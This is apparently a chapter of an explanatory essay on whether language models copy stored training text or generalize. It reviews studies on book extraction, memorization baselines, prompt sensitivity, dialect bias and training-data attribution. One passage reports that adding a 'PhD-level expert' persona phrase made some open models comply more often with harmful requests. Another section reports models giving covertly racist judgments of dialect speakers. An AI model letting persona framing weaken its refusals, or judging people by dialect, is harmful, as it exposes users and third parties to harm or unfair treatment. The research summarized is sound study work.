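Further training as an assistant does not remove the stored books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts produced 10% of the book or less.

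These numbers can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the 4.0% is weak evidence of how much of the novel it had stored.

The text that did not match is just as relevant to framing. When GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, none of its output counted as a copy, but it wrote about the same characters in the same scene. In the novel, a figure with flesh "pale as milk" comes out of a dark wood, and in GPT-4.1's version the figure comes out of the trees in armor "pale as bone". Ahmed and colleagues saw similar passages from all four models but did not measure how common these were.

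This counts against the lookup view, because the model wrote new sentences even when the prompt identified a particular famous book. The model clearly still used information about the story, which it could have learned from the novel itself or from the many summaries and discussions of it. A continuation can therefore depend heavily on a particular source without copying it.

### How long a match has to be

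A short match between a model's output and its training corpus may be a coincidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the corpus and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text at temperature 0.

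| Length of the continuation | Exact matches for passages in the corpus | Estimated rate for new passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For continuations of 10 tokens, the model matched new passages about a quarter as often as passages in the corpus. A researcher who tested only passages from the corpus would mistake these predictable continuations for memorized ones. At 50 tokens, the model matched only one of the supposedly new passages, and that passage turned out to be in the corpus.

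This comparison also answers an objection by Morris and colleagues, who correctly pointed out that a model can produce a string without having memorized it. Researchers can measure how likely the model is to produce similar text it has never seen, and count the string as evidence of memorization only if its probability is clearly higher. The method also works for famous texts such as "Mary Had a Little Lamb", because researchers can compare them with a newly written nursery rhyme.

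The 2026 study distinguishes what a model has memorized from what it would realistically write. As a baseline for *The Da Vinci Code*, the researchers used a later novel by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B gives passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any new passage in the later novel. But only 12.3% of the book lies in passages that would appear, with 95% certainty, within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other memorized passages have probabilities near 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, one of these would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to appear.

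Only the 12.3% supports the lookup view. The other passages left a trace in the weights that may well influence what the model writes about related topics, but in practice nobody will see the model reproduce them.

### A language model with a searchable store

Some systems do look up their training text. In *Generalization Through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) added a searchable store to an ordinary language model. They ran the trained model over its training text again and saved an entry for every position. Each entry's key is a list of 1,024 numbers that the network computes from the preceding text, and its value is the next word. The store for a corpus of Wikipedia articles had 103 million entries.

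To predict a word, the program computes the same kind of list for the new text and finds the 1,024 entries with the closest keys. Closer entries get more weight, and the program adds up the weights for each possible next word. It then mixes the resulting probabilities with those of the ordinary model:

p(word) = λ × p(word | store) + (1 − λ) × p(word | model).

For the Wikipedia articles, the best value of λ was 0.25. In one example, a passage about a New Zealand rugby team ended with the words "Having made a significant impact on the". The model alone gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of 0.124. The store contained a sentence saying that the team's captain had a lasting impact on the development of something, and gave the word a probability of 0.998. The combined probability is 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 ≈ 0.34. Anyone can read the stored sentence that raised the probability,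 which is impossible with GPT-3's weights.

The store lowered the model's perplexity on new articles from 18.65 to 16.12. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the next word as hard to predict, so lower is better.) This is evidence against the lookup view of ordinary models, because the store contained only text the model had already trained on. If the weights had worked like a searchable copy of that text, adding a second copy should have made little difference.

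Khandelwal and colleagues also tried to put the entire store into the weights by training a model until it predicted every word of its corpus perfectly. This was possible because the network was large enough and the corpus small enough. The resulting model predicted new text worse than the normally trained model, with a best perplexity of 28.59 compared with 17.96 on the same articles (lower is better).

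The experiment also suggests the most plausible form of the lookup view. The store's keys represent the text before a word and can match without identical wording, so "Dickens wrote" can find an entry for "Dickens is the author of". When Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the store with a model that matched short sequences of words, perplexity improved by only about 0.2. A defender of lookup could therefore say that the model matched the juice story to stored poisoning stories by theme. But the network has to learn from many texts which themes are similar, so this kind of lookup depends on generalization.

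### Signs of stored answers

A model might also store an answer without reproducing the words of any one text. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a sign of this in *The Reversal Curse*. GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but only 33% when the question named the parent and asked for the famous child. A person who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother also knows who her son is, even if the name does not come to mind right away.

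This difference could reflect the training data, because far more texts start from Tom Cruise than from his mother. Berglund and colleagues therefore trained models on statements about invented people, such as one that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". When the training statements named the person first, the models could not name the composer when asked about the work, and they gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The models seem to have stored each statement in a form they could look up only by the person's name.

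Yet the same models could usually reverse a statement that was in the prompt. They could make the inference, but training had not stored the fact in a form that allowed it. The reversal curse supports the idea that how a model stores a fact depends on the order of the words it learned the fact from, but it doesn't show that the model stores whole passages.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) examined tasks where the frequency of a text should not matter. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. Models also did better on common versions of a task than on rare versions that were equally simple. For example, GPT-4 was better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit,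 than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

Stored answers could explain some of this, because the web contains many temperature tables. But they can't explain the 13%, since an improbable sentence is unlikely to be in the corpus together with its encoded version. McCoy and colleagues offer the broader explanation that a model trained to predict text combines the evidence in the prompt with how probable the answer is in general, so it can make mistakes in decoding and still get the right answer when the sentence is a probable one. This is close to the Bayesian account of how a model infers the kind of text, and it doesn't require the model to look up stored text.

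McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. O1 was much better than the earlier models at rare versions of tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still did better on probable texts and tasks than on improbable ones, and it used fewer reasoning tokens for them.

On 28 April 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could finally count the *r*'s in "strawberry". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple…* (2026), a user then asked about "cranberry" and ChatGPT answered one. When the reporter tried both words on GPT-5.5, it correctly gave three for "strawberry" but gave two for "cranberry", which also has three. The reporter suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the solution for particular words.

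ChatGPT may well have learned its answer to the strawberry question from the training data, since the question has been a popular test for years. Another possible explanation is that a language model receives tokens instead of letters, so its input does not directly show how a word is spelled. This explains why counting letters is difficult, but not why one word is easier than another, unless the two split into tokens differently. The explanations could both be true, with tokens making the task hard in general and a stored answer helping with the strawberry question.

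If ChatGPT had stored an answer, it was tied to the specific word, because "cranberry" also has three *r*'s and a chatbot that had learned only to say "three" would have been right about both. But one wrong answer from a user and another from a reporter are very weak evidence, especially since ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run. A better test would be to ask about a few hundred words many times each, and compare famous examples with obscure words that split into similar tokens.

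### The missing source for the juice story

The experiments on books prove that language models store some passages, but they don't prove that an ordinary continuation is a stored passage. The researchers started from a known text and checked whether the model could complete it. For the juice story, there is only GPT-3's output, and nobody in the dispute has produced a text from which the model could have copied the death.

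The prompt was not in the corpus, so the definition by Carlini and colleagues does not apply. GPT-3 would have had to match the story to a similar one and reproduce that story's ending. This is possible, but finding "You are now dead" in the corpus would be weak evidence for it, because the phrase is only a few tokens long and OLMo 2 often produced 10-token matches by chance. The moral that GPT-3 added to one version is longer and more distinctive, so it would be better to search for that.

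The idea that GPT-3 spliced several stored passages together is even harder to test, because its supporters would have to say how long the pieces are. If each piece were a paragraph or even a long sentence, a search could find it. If a piece can be as short as "You are now", almost everything people write is also a splice of earlier texts, and the lookup view no longer differs from the view that the model generalizes.

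## How much wording still changes answers

The views described so far predict different effects from rewording. If a language model mostly follows word associations, almost any change to a prompt should affect its answers, even in newer models. If it infers what kind of text it is continuing, a change should matter mainly when it suggests a different setting, speaker or purpose. The stored-text view gives no firm prediction, because the effect depends on which passages a model has stored.

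### Colons, spaces and capital letters

This section starts with punctuation because it suggests very little about the kind of text. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took 53 tasks with a fixed set of answers and varied only the prompt's layout, including the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", the spacing, the capitalization and the numbering of the options. For each task, they drew ten layouts at random and recorded the spread in accuracy between the best and worst layouts.

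The median spread in accuracy for the Llama 2 and Falcon models tested was 7.5 percentage points, but some tasks had a spread of more than 70. In one of these, the smallest Llama 2 had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. It got 4.3% right when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% when there were no colons. Random guessing would get 25% right, so the colons must have pushed the model toward particular wrong labels, similar to the label preferences Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

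In a larger search with 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for the largest Llama 2 and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. Sclar and colleagues scored the two models differently, so this doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 was more robust. The spread also grows with the number of layouts, since a larger sample contains more extreme ones.

Changes in layout didn't consistently raise or lower accuracy. Sclar and colleagues built series of three layouts, each differing from the one before in a single detail. Accuracy rose or fell steadily in about a third of the series, as we would expect if the three scores were in random order. A layout that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. This suggests that a detail such as a colon didn't change what kind of text the prompt appeared to be, because models that learned from similar web pages should then have responded in similar ways.

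### Rigid scoring

Some of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. When Sclar and colleagues required an answer to begin with exactly the expected words, 24% of single changes in layout moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% when they checked which of the permitted answers the model gave the highest probability.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that even the second method exaggerates the problem. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Hua and colleagues then let the model answer freely and had another language model compare each answer with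 the correct one. The standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average accuracy was 90%.

The first method compares the probabilities of fixed answers, such as the letters A to D. The letters' probabilities reveal little if a model knows the answer but is about to write it out in words. The scoring method also affected which model looked best. The rankings of the four open models under different templates had an average correlation of 0.30 when scored by the first method and 0.92 when scored by the second. The judge doesn't always have to be a language model. On mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave equally stable results.

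The choice of template can change whether a model's answer is judged correct. Hua and colleagues had human graders read the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed the verdict. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the verdict on Gemma 2's answers changed for 48% of the questions. These runs were at temperature 0, so random draws can't explain the changes. Average accuracy stayed stable because gains on some questions made up for losses on others. These results suggest that the paper's conclusion, that template choice has minimal impact on correctness, is too strong.

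### Asking politely

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they tested politeness. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, running each question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question".

For GPT-4o, there was no significant overall difference between asking politely and ordering. But on one question, accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between the two prompts, and on another it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. With 100 runs per prompt, gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. For GPT-4o-mini, the polite prompt had a small overall advantage by one of three standards. The share of questions the model answered correctly in most runs was about 7 percentage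 points higher with that prompt.

Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which in theory should have made all 100 runs of a prompt identical. Commercial models often still vary slightly at this setting, probably because tiny rounding differences on the servers can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Near ties may also explain the large gaps, since even a very small effect of wording on the probabilities can then make the model give one answer most of the time.

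In another test, the prompt didn't ask for a fixed answer format. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's share fell by 12.1 points. The share that the models answered correctly in most runs hardly changed, so asking for a fixed format mainly made them more consistent. Some of the effect may again come from scoring, because free-form answers are harder for a program to read.

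### How many outputs a comparison needs

Many claims about wording rest on a single output for each version of a prompt. To see how little this proves, suppose that an ominous story ends in harm in 30% of runs and a neutral one in 10%. If a researcher runs each story once, the possible results are:

| Result of one run each | Probability |
|---|---|
| Harm only in the ominous story | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% |
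| Harm only in the neutral story | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% |
| Same outcome in both | 66% |

The researcher would see a difference only about a third of the time, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Two runs of the same ominous story would differ more often, in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases. A different ending after a rewording is therefore no evidence that the rewording had an effect, unless the researcher also knows how much the endings vary when the wording stays the same.

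More runs help, but slowly. If the first prompt leads to harm in a share *p₁* of *n₁* runs and the second in a share *p₂* of *n₂* runs, an approximate 95% interval for the true difference is

*p₁* − *p₂* ± 1.96 × √[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂*].

| Harm after the first prompt | Harm after the second prompt | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 20 points | −4 to 44 points |
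| 60 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 20 points | 12 to 28 points |

With 20 runs each, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one twice as large as observed, while with 200 runs each, the effect is clear. Ten times as many runs make the confidence interval only about three times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

The interval accounts only for randomness in the outputs, not for the choice of question or story. If Meincke and colleagues had tested only the question with the 61-point gap, they would have had a fairly precise estimate (49 to 70 points) but could have drawn the wrong conclusion about politeness.

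### Prompts that point toward an answer

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, studied prompts that, unlike politeness, clearly point toward a particular answer. They gave three small assistant models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left the matter open. They used four prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to focus on whether the first sentence supported the second, one on whether it made the second false, and one on whether it left the second undetermined.

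| | SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) | Qwen3 (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the neutral prompt | 47.6% | 62.4% | 85.8% |
| Pairs that got different answers from different prompts | 57.0% | 35.0% | 24.4% |
| Contradictions found, neutral prompt | 28.9% | 18.7% | 80.7% |
| Contradictions found, "makes it false" prompt | 44.6% | 45.2% | 97.0% |
| Open cases found, neutral prompt | 22.2% | 77.2% | 89.2% |
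| Open cases found, "undetermined" prompt | 52.7% | 96.4% | 97.0% |

These effects have a clear direction, unlike those of punctuation. The exception is the prompt about support, which helped SmolLM2 find more implications, barely affected Qwen3 and slightly lowered the number that Mistral found. A shift toward one answer could also make a model less accurate. The "undetermined" prompt reduced Qwen3's overall accuracy from 85.8% to 75.4% because the model called too many cases undetermined.

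None of the three special instructions contains the name of the answer it favors. The model had to choose "contradiction" after reading "false" and "neutral" after reading "underdetermined". So the tendency to repeat earlier words, which Niu and colleagues found, can't fully explain the shifts, although associations between words with related meanings could still contribute.

An instruction to focus on something is also more than framing. A person told to "focus on whether this is false" will reasonably look harder for contradictions, and a model trained to follow instructions should do the same. Kim and colleagues used only one wording for each instruction, so they can't separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of its wording.

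The effects were weaker when the prompt described how to approach a task without favoring an answer. Kim and colleagues tested four prompts on questions that require several facts. The prompts told the models to answer directly, find the supporting facts first, look for a connecting fact, or make a comparison. Mistral's share of exactly correct answers stayed between 40% and 43%. Qwen3's was between 58.5% and 60% with three of the prompts, but 52.5% with the comparison prompt, which did not suit half of the questions.

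### Flattery, threats and expert roles

Popular advice on prompting includes many phrases that supposedly improve a model's answers. One blogger put nine of them in front of prompts and compared the results with those from the prompts alone. The phrases included flattery, a threat to end the session and an instruction to take a deep breath. The blogger tested a small and a large version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model.

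Most of the effects on performance were too small to interpret. On GPQA Diamond, all nine phrases lowered accuracy by 1.2% to 6.8% of its original value, with a standard error of about 8.6%. On programming problems, the changes ranged from −1.5% to +3.6%, with a standard error of 2.8%. The blogger recommends the deep breath as the most reliable phrase, but its gains of 1.0% in programming and 2.4% on a test of common misconceptions are smaller than the standard errors. Testing nine phrases on three benchmarks also gives 27 comparisons. Even if the phrases had no effect, 27 independent comparisons would have a 75% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level.

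The largest change came from an instruction to adopt the voice of "a PhD-level expert", which lowered accuracy on the misconceptions test by 12%. This is surprising because experts should believe fewer myths, so a model that simply imitated the author a prompt suggests should have become more accurate. The standard error was 4%, so the effect may be real, but it comes from a single run and needs repeating.

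The blogger tested refusals more thoroughly, with 16 runs of 440 harmful requests. The expert phrase made the Qwen models comply 40.5% more often and the Llama models 18.5% more often, while gpt-oss complied 30% less often. These are relative changes, so a 40% increase could mean a rise from 10 to 14 requests in 100. Every phrase reduced gpt-oss's compliance by 28% to 41%, including the deep-breath phrase. Perhaps its training taught it to treat unusual additions to a harmful request as a sign of manipulation. But all nine comparisons use the same baseline, so an unusually high baseline would also make every phrase appear to reduce compliance.

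The result for the expert phrase fits the kind-of-text view fairly well, since an expert in a technical document explains things that a cautious assistant would not. But it isn't a clean test, because the phrase also includes an instruction to be "rigorous and precise", which could reduce refusals by itself.

### Whether stronger models vary less

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, Qwen3 was the most accurate model and changed its answers least. It is smaller than Mistral, so size alone can't explain the difference. Hua and colleagues found a similar pattern on ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 0.9 points for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B (83% accuracy), and 0.4 points for the strongest, GPT-4.1-mini (96%).

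Some of this is simple arithmetic, because a model that gets 96% right has little room for its score to vary. If right and wrong answers varied at random, its standard deviation would be about half that of a model that gets 83% right. The observed ratio is 0.4. A fairer comparison would use questions that are equally difficult for each model, or count how often individual answers change.

Larger models were only slightly more stable in the test of refusals. The expert phrase increased compliance by 15.3% in the large models and 19.4% in the small ones. Sclar and colleagues found that models were still sensitive to layout when they were larger or had further training on instructions. All of these models are old or small compared with the best ones of 2026, so the trend may differ today.

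### The same statement in another dialect

Most of the changes so far have been to the instructions around a question, but researchers can also change a text's dialect while keeping its meaning the same. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One pair begins with "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They inserted each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They found similar results with tweets that differed in meaning as well as dialect.

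The experiment covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and none of its prompts mentioned race. In a separate test, Hofmann and colleagues asked the models about African Americans directly. An earlier version of the article, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the most strongly associated adjectives in each case.

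| Model | When the prompt names African Americans | When the prompt quotes the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

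The dialect also affected decisions. Hofmann and colleagues described imaginary trials in which the only evidence was the defendant's statement. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants described as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard instead of professor or economist.

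Hofmann and colleagues found that individual features of African American English, such as "finna" (about to), were enough to produce the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features had a stronger effect. A general bias against nonstandard writing can't account for the stereotypes, because they repeated the test with Appalachian English and with texts that contained random errors, and neither explained the results.

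Larger models predicted text in the dialect more accurately but produced stronger stereotypes about its speakers, even as their statements about African Americans became less negative. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, ratings of the adjectives for African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while ratings of those for the dialect stayed close to −1. This is probably because developers look for open racism when they filter texts and rate answers, but rarely for prejudice about dialects. The newest model in the study was GPT-4 from 2023, and developers may have dealt with the problem since then.

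These results fit the idea that a model infers who is speaking, since dialect is a strong clue about the speaker and larger models are better at recognizing it. But if GPT-4 inferred only that the speaker was African American, it should have chosen the same flattering adjectives as when the prompt named the group. The model may infer something more specific, such as the kind of website or character that usually goes with such sentences. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the web contains parodies of African American English. The word-association view explains the contrast more easily, because the name of a group and the words of a dialect can each have their own associations, and further training can change one set without changing the other.

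### The same question in English and Chinese

Changing a prompt's language replaces almost every token and also suggests a different reader. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) examines whether prompts in Chinese make language models respond in ways that psychologists have associated with East Asian cultures. The differences were small but in the expected direction. With Chinese prompts, models rated explanations that focus on individuals lower (4.68, compared with 4.74 in English) and those that focus on groups higher (3.05, compared with 2.93), differences of 0.23 and 0.34 standard deviations.

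A third task had the opposite result. People from East Asia tend to describe the background of a scene in more detail, but the models mentioned more objects in English (10.9 on average) than in Chinese (10.1). If a Chinese prompt made a model adopt a whole Chinese way of thinking, the Chinese descriptions should have mentioned more. The effect of language may depend on what Chinese texts say about each topic.

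Language had a larger effect on advice about mental health. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, researchers gave ChatGPT-4o the same message about a friend, in either English or Chinese. On average, the model rated its likelihood of recommending a therapist at 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese. It rated the friend's depression only slightly higher in English (68.2 compared with 66.7).

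The researchers also varied where the people in the message lived. ChatGPT rated the depression as more severe when they were native speakers of Chinese living in China than when they were native speakers of English living in the United States (68.6 compared with 66.3). Writing the message in Chinese had lowered the rating, so, as with dialect, an indirect clue did not have the same effect as an explicit statement. However, the differences are tiny and may not hold for other messages.

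Translation adds another problem, because words that look equivalent may differ in meaning. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compares how seven models rate humans and AI in English and Chinese. The models rated humans as more emotionally perceptive than AI in English but showed no such difference in Chinese. When the researchers had the Chinese terms translated back into English, the term for emotional perceptiveness suggested consideration for others more than sensitivity to their feelings, so the models may have answered a different question in Chinese. The preference for humans was also weaker in Chinese for intrinsic worth, which was translated accurately, but this difference only just reached statistical significance.

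### Which view fits the pattern

The stable averages count against a strong version of the word-association view. If the surface of a prompt controlled the answer, average accuracy should have varied more across the 12 versions of the instructions after Hua and colleagues fixed the scoring. The view fits the results on individual questions better, since wording still has large effects there. But nobody has shown that the words "I order" have associations that favor one answer to a physics question over another. The effects go in both directions and mostly cancel out, so a near tie between two answers is a simpler explanation. That explanation is compatible with every view, because even a model that understood the question could be unsure of the answer and be pushed either way.

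The kind-of-text view leads us to expect clearer effects from a dialect or a pointed instruction than from a paraphrase, and they do have clearer effects. The details of the juice story are more like a dialect than a colon, because they suggest something about the text. But the view doesn't explain why a colon could make Llama 2 lose most of its accuracy, or why giving models an expert role led to more answers based on myths. It would also lead us to expect politeness to have a consistent effect on the quality of answers, because politeness suggests a different relationship between the speaker and the reader, but GPT-4o showed no consistent effect.

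Retrieval could also produce large changes on individual questions, if one wording matched a stored passage and another did not. To test this, researchers would have to compare questions that were in the training corpus with similar ones that were not. None of the experiments on politeness or templates made this comparison.

The dialect experiment offers the best chance of testing the word-association view against the kind-of-text view. Researchers could add a sentence identifying the speaker, for example as a surgeon who grew up in Atlanta, much as they could label the juice story as a diary entry. If the model was using the dialect to infer who is speaking, the dialect should then matter much less.

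## Whether an answer can be traced to particular training texts

Varying a prompt's wording can show that its framing changed the answer, but not which training texts made the model respond that way. *Training-data attribution* methods estimate which training texts contributed to an output. Some search the corpus for passages that share wording with the output. These searches can cover trillions of tokens, but a match doesn't show that the passage caused the output. Other methods, known as *influence functions*, address cause by estimating how much the output's probability would change if a particular text had been given more weight in training. For a large model, researchers can do this only with rough approximations and a small sample of the corpus.

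### A sorted list of every passage

Reading through a whole corpus for each search would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, solved this problem with a *suffix array*, which lists every position in a text in sorted order. Take the text "the cat saw the dog". Start at each of the five words, read to the end, and sort the results alphabetically:

1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
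3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

Passages that begin with the same words are now next to each other. To count "the", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, which are 4 and 5, so the count is two. Because the list is sorted, the program can halve the search range at every step, so it needs about 40 steps to find each end in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

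The index can also serve as a simple language model. The program finds *s*, the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and checks what follows it there:

p(next token *w* | prompt) = count(*s* followed by *w*) / count(*s*).

Liu and colleagues tested the program on documents by human writers, after removing texts from the corpus that overlapped heavily with them. It gave the actual next token a probability of more than 0.5 in 47% of cases. For at least half of the tokens, the six tokens before them also appeared in the corpus in the same order. People therefore often repeat six-token sequences from existing texts when they write something new, so a match of that length between a model's output and its corpus is weak evidence that the output came from a particular text.

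This program is the strictest version of the stored-text view, and it could hardly produce the framing effect in the juice story. The prompt ends with "You are very thirsty. So you", and a match of about six tokens would include nothing before the sentence about thirst, so the cold, the sniffing and the carelessness would not affect the next word. Only the looser version of the view, in which a model matches stories by theme, could explain the death.

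Liu and colleagues also had Llama 2 70B continue documents. At temperature 0, its text matched the corpus in longer runs than human writing did, and drawing tokens at random made the runs shorter. Experiments at temperature 0 may therefore make a model look more dependent on stored text than it is in ordinary use.

### How OLMoTrace works

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, turned this index into a tool for the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with their training data. For the assistant model OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the examples from its further training. It processes a response in five steps:

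1. Starting from each token of the response, the program finds the longest passage that also occurs in the corpus. One search per token is enough. Even if the rest of the response is not in the corpus, its place in the sorted list is next to the passage that shares the most opening tokens with it. In the example above, "the dog barked" would come right after "the dog". The program ignores matches that lie inside longer ones, continue past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
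2. It multiplies the corpus frequencies of all the tokens in a match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. This favors long matches and rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, as well as excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a formula from search engines that counts the words a document shares with the prompt and the response and gives rare words more weight.

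The first three steps need the most computation and take about 4.5 seconds for a response of average length. In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found them in hobbit fan fiction. In another, OLMo solved a competition math problem, and one line of its calculation appeared verbatim in the data from its further training.

### Why a match does not prove a cause

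Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as having caused the output. If the developers had removed the hobbit story from the corpus, OLMo would probably still have written that somebody was going on an adventure, because characters often say this. The ranking doesn't show whether a document caused the output, because it measures whether the document is on the same topic. When GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five 1.50, but even a highly relevant document may have had no effect on the output.

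The tool would also present chance matches as possible sources. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B produces some ten-token matches by coincidence.

A missing match is not reliable evidence either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which variables and other elements had been renamed. The tool did well with excerpts of 7 tokens. With excerpts of more than 15 tokens, it fell behind another search method by 29.7 to 45.3 points on a measure of how highly it ranked the true source. Longer excerpts made the results worse because they contained more changed names. Each changed name interrupts the match, leaving fragments that also occur in many other files.

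Similarly, if a model retold a stored story about arsenic in wine as one about grape juice in cranberry juice, a text search would find only fragments such as "You are now". Such searches are best at finding long, exact copies, which are the clearest cases of retrieval. They provide little evidence about other possible explanations of an output.

### The formula for influence

Influence functions come from statistics. Suppose a corpus contains *N* texts and training has found the parameters θ that minimize the average loss. Now give one text *z* a little extra weight ε, so that training has to minimize

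(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*zᵢ*, θ) + ε *L*(*z*, θ).

At the new minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, starting from ε = 0, gives *H* dθ/dε + ∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0. The parameters therefore change at the rate −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ), and the effect on any quantity *f* that depends on them is

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

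- θ is the list of the model's parameters after training.
- *f*(θ) is the quantity to explain, usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an output after a prompt.
- ∇*f*(θ) is the gradient of *f*, which gives the rate at which *f* changes as each parameter increases. The ᵀ (for "transposed") turns this column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.
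- *L*(*z*, θ) is the model's loss on the text *z*, and ∇*L*(*z*, θ) is its gradient.
- *H* is the Hessian, a square table of the second derivatives of the average loss over the corpus. It measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move away from the minimum. *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose a model has one parameter, that raising it by one unit would increase *f* by 3 and reduce the loss on *z* by 2, and that the curvature *H* is 4. The influence of *z* is then −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. It is positive because the change that makes *z* more probable also makes the output more probable. With a curvature of 40, the influence would be only 0.15, because moving the parameter would worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the corpus more.

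### What large models require

For a model with 52 billion parameters, *H* would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate influence in models of this size by simplifying the calculation in several ways. The researchers studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

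| What the formula calls for | What Grosse and colleagues used instead | What they may have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the minimum of its loss | Small changes around the final parameters, with a constant added to the curvature so that the inverse exists | Abilities that depend on larger reorganizations during training |
| The full table *H* | A separate approximation for each layer, built from much smaller tables | Effects that require several layers to change together |
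| All parameters | Only those in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately | Changes in the attention heads |
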